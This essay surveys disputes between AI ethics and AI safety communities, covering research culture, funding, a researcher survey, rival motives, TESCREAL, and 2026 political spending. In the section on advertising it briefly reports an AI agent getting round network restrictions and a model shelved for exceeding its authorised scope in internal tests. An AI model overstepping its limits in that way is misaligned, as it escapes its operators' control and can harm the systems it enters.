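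Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Scholars who agree have a reason to publish elsewhere, where fewer engineers will read their work.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of the AI safety community's culture, appeared in the same journal. It describes four activities that hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It gives the example of a hypothetical computer science student whose moral purpose, career plan and reading list all come from this community. The student reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*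 in a university club, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading safety papers on a forum.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that people need to understand this mixture of moral conviction and technical claims to judge the claims. The mixture is a good reason to look for outside confirmation, but it doesn't show that any claim is false, since medical students also get their ideals, careers and textbooks from one profession. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that hardly anyone else has, so nobody knows whether the field would look any more open.

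AI safety experts also disagree with one another, despite their shared culture. McLean interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

### Funders and careers

American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so the field depends heavily on a few donors. In 2022 these included Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which supported longtermist projects until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that year. The most prominent today is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer, it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the site's criticism of the field's closeness more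 credible.

The ten American foundations promised a similar sum, more than $200 million, for work on present harms. They may not pay all of it, and neither figure covers all the funding in its field. But on the safety side, one organisation's judgement about which research is promising can affect a large part of the field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for tracing models' internal mechanisms misguided and blames it on Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

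Personal ties strengthen the effect. Safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices and friends, and sometimes homes, with people who fund them or work at AI companies. METR, whose measurements are often cited in arguments about AI progress, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from AI companies. This is a good reason to want others to replicate its results, though not to dismiss them.

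Researchers' opinions may also affect where they work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Transformer that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately gone into industry, partly because companies have the computing power. That leaves university researchers more sceptical on average, even if nobody changes their mind. Transformer's writer thinks this has probably made industry too optimistic and universities too sceptical.

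Secrecy would make the problem worse, because academics can't learn much from colleagues who have moved to a company if the company decides what they may publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering.

### What AI researchers believe and know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a small survey that tests whether researchers divide this way. Field emailed 1,090 researchers, students and engineers, and 111 replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The table gives average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

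| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

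People in industry were no more confident than academics that existing methods could produce AGI, so the survey doesn't support Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, but it doesn't refute it either. The averages for safety researchers are all consistent with whole numbers divided by seven, and those for industry with whole numbers divided by 14, which suggests that only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered. "Industry" also includes any engineer who works with AI, while Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about the people most excited by it.

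The results for the whole sample are more reliable, though people who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply. They suggest that the typical AI researcher doubts the danger but does not resent the people who study it. About 43% thought that catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, and only 17% agreed that safety work often wastes time.

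Many respondents didn't know the arguments well. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Field's abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at only 21%, but the detailed results imply that at least 37% had. Safety researchers were less familiar with some standard ideas in machine learning.

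The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety, and Field concludes that advocates should begin by explaining safety concepts. That may help, but these respondents could know little about safety because they find the danger far-fetched and so have little reason to study it. Field didn't ask about any concepts from AI ethics, so the survey can't show, for example, how many safety researchers could explain disparate impact, which is when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others.

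### Attempts to join the fields

One way to close the gap is to define AI safety broadly enough to include ethics research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI. Most work on bias would then be safety research. They find the definition appealing but point out that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Adopting it also wouldn't change who sits on grant committees, and ethics researchers might reasonably object to being treated as a branch of another field.

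The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring the AI ethics and AI safety communities together. It held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025, according to ICT4Peace, which took part. The second, at UNESCO's headquarters in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. It included a panel on human values and social norms, described in AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*.

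Attendance shows interest, but people at the same conference can still go to different talks. Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in the 2026 proceedings, complain that IASEAI's own call for papers still tends to put ethics and safety in separate tracks. They want the association to run workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. If it does, repeating their co-authorship study in a few years could show whether the workshops worked.

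Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more bridging between the fields, but not in every case. Separate groups can pursue different lines of inquiry without compromising them to reach agreement. Researchers who ignore the dispute can concentrate on technical work and may protect their funding from politics. Confrontation can also be useful when it exposes an assumption that one side has stopped noticing. These are good reasons not to merge the fields, especially while nobody knows which is closer to being right about AI. But separate inquiry only helps if each group eventually reads the other's findings.

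The division between AI ethics and AI safety matters most when one field's remedy causes the other field's problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making language models less abusive have biased their predictions against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only abuse would count such a method as a success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Researchers could work on either proposal without first agreeing about the chance of extinction.

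## Motives, money and political alliances

Most people in these disputes doubt that their opponents simply believe what they say. Bender and Hanna say that talk of extinction sells software. Andreessen says that safety rules suit companies that want fewer rivals. Timnit Gebru traces both longtermism and accelerationism to eugenics, and several writers say that critics like Bender are in denial. These suspicions mattered more in 2026, when the groups began spending heavily on elections and looking for allies.

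### What a motive can show

A motive affects how much weight someone's word deserves. In terms of probability, hearing a person say that a danger is real should change the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × P(they say it if it's real) / P(they say it if it isn't)

Suppose someone gives a danger a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. To update those odds after a warning, they multiply them by the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if it isn't. If a company would warn about the danger 90% of the time either way, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If an employee with shares to lose would speak up 60% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the ratio is 6. The odds become 6 to 9, and the chance rises to 40%.

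A company's motive can make its warning worthless as evidence, but it rarely makes the warning evidence against the danger. For that, the company would have to be more likely to give the warning when the danger was imaginary than when it was real, and nobody has shown this. Motives also don't affect the correctness of arguments that other people can check, such as Bostrom's calculation about delay.

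### Talk of extinction as advertising

In Bender's version of this charge, anyone who believes in an all-powerful machine will want to buy it. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Aftermath, makes the broader point that most of the current conversation about AI serves as advertising. In *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, the writer Gita Jackson linked the spread of one talking point to Anthropic's latest round of fundraising. That is weak evidence, because the big AI companies raise money so often that almost any article will coincide with a round.

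A better test is whether companies ever act on their warnings when doing so hurts their business. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another of its agents got round network restrictions, OpenAI announced a much wider pause. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

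The shelved release is hard to explain as advertising, because a company that sells agents to businesses gains little if its customers hear that its newest agent goes beyond its instructions.

But all this followed break-ins at real companies. By the end of September, a Senate committee chairman's investigation and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry had given OpenAI ordinary legal reasons for caution, which a company can act on without believing that AI will end humanity. It is also unclear how much a pause in training costs a company, since it can keep selling the models it already has. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

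The AI companies' record on safety promises gives only weak support to critics who doubt that the companies sincerely fear AI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. People who had made the pledge for show would be likely to drop it, but so would people who sincerely fear AI and trust their rivals even less.

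Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Transformer that newcomers see AI chief executives say their technology might destroy the world and then build it, and conclude that they must either be "complete psychopaths" or not really believe it. The executives may instead expect somebody worse to build it if they don't. That belief is convenient for anyone who wants to build it anyway, but that doesn't make it false.

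Warnings about AI are more credible when they come from people with no financial stake in it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Coxon could still be wrong, but the claim that such warnings are advertising can't explain why he would give up shares in the company, or why many academics agree with him.

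### Incumbents on both sides

Andreessen's comparison with bootleggers implies that the leading AI companies will pay for strict rules. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that one of these companies, Anthropic, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for binding rules on the most advanced AI. According to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli summary of reporting by Politico, the money came as Anthropic was expected to go public.

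But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the opposing group, Leading the Future. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. The group wants a single light federal law that would override state laws. Brockman's donation is evidence against the claim that strict rules obviously protect market leaders such as OpenAI.

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September. That doesn't necessarily contradict its president's donations, because a national law can be weaker than the state laws it replaces. Whether a rule amounts to regulatory capture depends on its text, as with California's SB-1047, and on who has to obey it.

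The charge is more plausible against agreements between companies. Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

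Embedded evaluators cost a company money and may embarrass it, so offering to host them is some evidence of sincerity. An agreement among rivals to slow down, by contrast, saves them all money, and governments may be asked to enforce it against newcomers who haven't joined. These are reasons for governments to supervise such a deal closely, but not to rule it out, since a joint agreement would be useful when no company can leave the race on its own.

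### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and set out the theory the next year in a paper for *First Monday*. It stands for transhumanism (using technology to improve humans), extropianism (an optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway machine intelligence), cosmism (spreading intelligent life through the universe), rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism.

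Gebru and Torres argue that these are one overlapping bundle of ideologies, with shared founders and roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They say that people who fear AI and people who want it faster disagree about how to reach the same utopia, and that both use imagined futures to justify "attempts to build unscoped systems which are inherently unsafe". The builders of an unscoped system haven't defined what it is for, so nobody can test whether it's safe for its intended use. This engineering criticism is the best part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the claim about eugenics.

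In *Effective obfuscation*, written for Citation Needed in late 2023, Molly White makes a similar case without tracing the ideas' history. She argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism both assume a superhuman AI is coming soon and can both justify nearly anything a rich follower already wants to do. She asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and concluded that their own fortunes were indefensible. She acknowledges that some effective altruists give away a large share of their income and live modestly.

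The movements concerned with long-term AI risk and accelerationism overlap. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both called themselves transhumanists, and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and the founding notes of e/acc both describe a hopeful future in which minds spread across the stars. Transhumanism is also linked to eugenics through Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society.

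People assigned to the supposed bundle say it doesn't exist. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Ozy Brennan complained in *Asterisk* that the theory treats very different philosophies as one and takes thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes went further and called it a left-wing conspiracy theory. Effective altruists who joined to buy malaria nets are understandably surprised to hear that they are part of a eugenic project.

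The two AI campaign networks spent tens of millions of dollars fighting each other in 2026, but that does not rule out a shared ideology. Catholics and Protestants fought wars over a creed they mostly shared, and the 2023 documents show that long-term-risk advocates and accelerationists share a belief in much more powerful AI.

The argument from origins is weaker. Ronald Fisher, who popularised the P value, was a committed eugenicist, but nobody rejects drug trials that use it because of his views. A belief's origins matter when the belief still depends on the original mistake. Gebru and Torres would say that it does here, because people who rank minds by intelligence are repeating what eugenicists did. Some talk about superintelligence deserves that criticism. But the argument for AI risk only requires a system that is good at achieving its goals, so it doesn't depend on ranking minds.

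### Denial

Some people also question the critics' motives. Bender (January 2026) replied to two of them in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*. Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, had written about "AI denialism", and Ethan Mollick, a business professor, had said that critics who call AI a scam aren't taking part in the conversation about how to reduce its harms.

Bender answers that the label dismisses people as frightened, badly informed or prone to wishful thinking, when they have considered the boosters' premises and rejected them. She points out that she and Hanna wrote a book. Other people who resist AI are organising against data centres, bargaining over automation at work or helping students see through marketing. She also rejects Mollick's suggestion that critics should try as hard as they can to make AI succeed at difficult tasks, saying it isn't her job to do the companies' beta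 testing.

This fully answers the claim that critics have withdrawn from public life, but only partly answers the claim that they're wrong about the technology. Bender says that whether AI "is a thing" is not the conversation people need to have. But a union bargaining over automation needs to know whether the employer can replace its members, and someone has to test the latest systems to find out.

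A month later, in Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans compared the critics with climate deniers. He thinks saying that a model "only predicts the next token" proves as little as saying that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. Even that small amount can warm the planet, because carbon dioxide molecules absorb infrared radiation.

The comparison with climate denial is good as a point about mechanisms but goes too far as a description of the people. Climate deniers reject a strong scientific consensus, and no such consensus exists about when AGI will arrive or whether it will be dangerous. Many of the AI researchers in Field's survey thought that catastrophic risks were overstated. "Denial" is a fair word for refusing to look at what current models can do, but not for looking and still doubting that they lead to AGI.

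### Is the left missing out?

The comparison was part of a longer argument in "The left is missing out on AI", where Kagan-Kans claimed that left-wing intellectuals had convinced themselves that AI was fake and had therefore left the discussion of its future to the right. He quoted versions of the autocomplete argument from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had called this abdication a "generational mistake".

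Kagan-Kans thought conservative magazines understood the technology better, though he didn't credit the right with wise policy. He cited a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. He granted that sceptics had reasons. The policy writer Matt Bruenig told him that the technology industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which Bruenig considered useless for production. Kagan-Kans made exceptions for politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety law.

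A few quotations from magazines can't show what a whole movement thinks. A historian who commented on the article said that humanities scholars mostly worry about what chatbots have done to education, a concern that makes sense only if the chatbots work.

Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, which described Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter. *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses his interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Merchant sees this disruption as part of an old struggle for power, in which bosses use new machines to deskill and destabilise their workers. He doesn't dwell on how clever the models are, because a boss can do this even with a machine that does the job badly, as long as the workers believe the threat.

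In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy found Merchant persuasive but mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. Bracy runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI rules in California. She thinks it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is near, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a programme for it. In her view, progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" while ordinary people worry about their children, their relationships and what it means to be human. She found Steve Bannon's case for regulating AI more compelling than anything from her own side. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* criticises the same weakness, asking how people who doubt that human nature exists can put human agency ahead of machine efficiency.

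Bracy is probably right about campaigning, but AI's capability matters again once a party has to write laws. Stronger unions may be the answer if AI makes some jobs worse, but they won't be enough if it abolishes most jobs.

### From Bernie to Bannon

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its proposal for a conditional ban on superintelligence as a public statement, which drew the broadest alliance so far. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

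The institute later invited people from what the organisers called the "Bernie-to-Bannon" continuum to a conference in New Orleans. Bracy attended and had never met 97% of the people there, including religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had been hurt or killed after using chatbots. She was surprised by how much they agreed on. Over two days, the attendees wrote a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which combines limits on corporate power with protection for families.

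In late April 2026 Sanders held an event in Washington on the existential threat of AI. His guests were Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Sanders said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". Krueger said the danger came from autonomous agents rather than chatbots, and thought superintelligence might arrive within about five years. Zeng, by contrast, hoped that a superintelligence could learn to be altruistic, and that people might become kinder in order to teach it.

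In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed the event with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. They were dismayed that Sanders, who has a long record on labour rights, had mentioned workers and data centres only in passing. Maréchal had admired an earlier press conference at which he appeared with leaders from the nurses', teachers' and car workers' unions. She thought effective altruist money in congressional races had since encouraged him to fall for the fallacy that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. She also disliked the comparison with nuclear weapons. She said nobody imagines that a bomb makes decisions, whereas talk of rogue AI shifts responsibility away from the people who build and sell it.

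That objection works against careless language but less well against Sanders's policy, since a pause or a treaty would bind the companies and governments Maréchal wants to hold responsible. Bender argued that a treaty makes little sense when private companies carry out the activity it would control. But private companies made the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and a treaty phased them out.

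Hanna demanded evidence when Krueger said that AI companies now use AI to write almost all their code. That was reasonable, though a figure Anthropic published a month later for its merged code supports part of his claim.

### Washington

Accelerationists have had more influence on the American government than either of the other groups, but they haven't got everything they wanted. In May 2025 technology companies promoted a clause in the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to ynet. The attempt provoked an opposing coalition of consumer advocates, antitrust groups and AI engineers who feared the technology but had grown rich from it.

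The government's tone changed somewhat after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Trump said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. He promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

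Long-term-risk advocates can take some comfort that the president now uses the word "superintelligence" and accepts the principle of outside audits. Critics of generative AI can fairly say that the companies get to police themselves, which these critics have always suspected was the purpose of warnings of doom. Accelerationists have little to complain about, since the accord doesn't slow anyone down.

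### The first AI election

Andreessen's firm and Brockman launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with $100 million. It is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Brad Carson, a former congressman, co-founded Public First to oppose it. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to punish candidates for their ties to the industry. The table combines results from Gage and from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

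| Network | Main donors | Aim | Reported spending | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | One light federal law | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races undecided |
| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, other safety advocates | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
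| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability | – | All 10 candidates they opposed lost |

Official records give lower totals. Gage counts $27.9 million of declared independent spending on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the other.

Leading the Future's record looks better than Public First's, but most of its candidates were standing in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how safe seats raise a success rate, using figures from the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which boasted a rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future picked three competitive general-election races and lost them all, by Gage's count. One was in South Carolina, where a group linked to the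 network spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the advertising did, so Carson gave AI too much credit in calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and the Democrats whom Public First backed in close races won while its Republicans mostly lost. Of the 10 defeated candidates in the last row, nine were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, who lost to a challenger from his left. She had attacked him for accepting help from AI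 super PACs, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

The general election was also a poor test of AI money because so little of it went to contested races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a late October finding by The Intercept that those races had received only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending. The two big networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Bores.

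Bores lost his primary in June, even though Public First spent more supporting him ($15 million) than Leading the Future spent opposing him ($8 million), according to NDTV Profit. Afterwards, Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future because OpenAI's staff objected so strongly, and the group's only named Democratic donor later said he wouldn't give again.

Votes on data centres are better evidence of what people think about the industry, since ballot measures carry no party label. The industry lost 40 of 41 local measures. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only imposed zoning or approval rules. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, but this was still a heavy defeat.

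In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Adam Kovacevich, an industry lobbyist, noted that the issue ranked last of the five subjects in the poll. Merchant accepts that most voters were thinking mainly about the economy and Trump.

None of this guarantees new laws. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left, and its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. People who want no regulation only have to block bills, so accelerationists can keep the policy they want even if they lose elections for some time.

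### Same law, different reasons

Critics and long-term-risk advocates cooperate most easily when they are trying to block a policy. Both opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Bracy's coalition wants states to protect workers and civil rights, while safety advocates want them to control the most advanced models. A federal override would prevent states from doing either, so the two groups could fight it together without agreeing on what the state laws should contain.

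Concern about children and jobs has also become common ground, partly by design. ynet attributes the safety campaigners' success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into worries about work, children and data centres, much as Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended. Democrats broadcast 659 election advertisements about data centres in this cycle, after broadcasting none between 2020 and 2024.

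Data centres are a less stable basis for an alliance. Sanders responded to the November votes by calling for a national ban. Someone who fears extinction may welcome that, because less computing power means slower training. The Cato Institute notes, however, that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Building a data centre there instead of in Ohio would satisfy a local family worried about noise and electricity bills, but someone worried about superintelligence would consider it just as dangerous. Anthropic, which pays for much of the safety campaign, also needs data centres as much as its rivals do.

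They disagree more sharply about the proposed ban on superintelligence. Bender thinks superintelligence will never exist, so she would lose nothing directly from the ban. But she believes that campaigning for it advertises the companies' products and takes up politicians' attention. Maréchal would also find it hard to join a coalition that includes Bannon, because she considers the technology industry's alliance with Trump a far more urgent danger than any machine.

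Safety advocates and left-wing critics of AI don't always want the same people in Congress. In March a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, hold off a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and has promised to regulate chatbots, so she was an obvious choice for safety advocates. A left-wing critic could see the same spending as an AI company's money keeping a progressive out of Congress.
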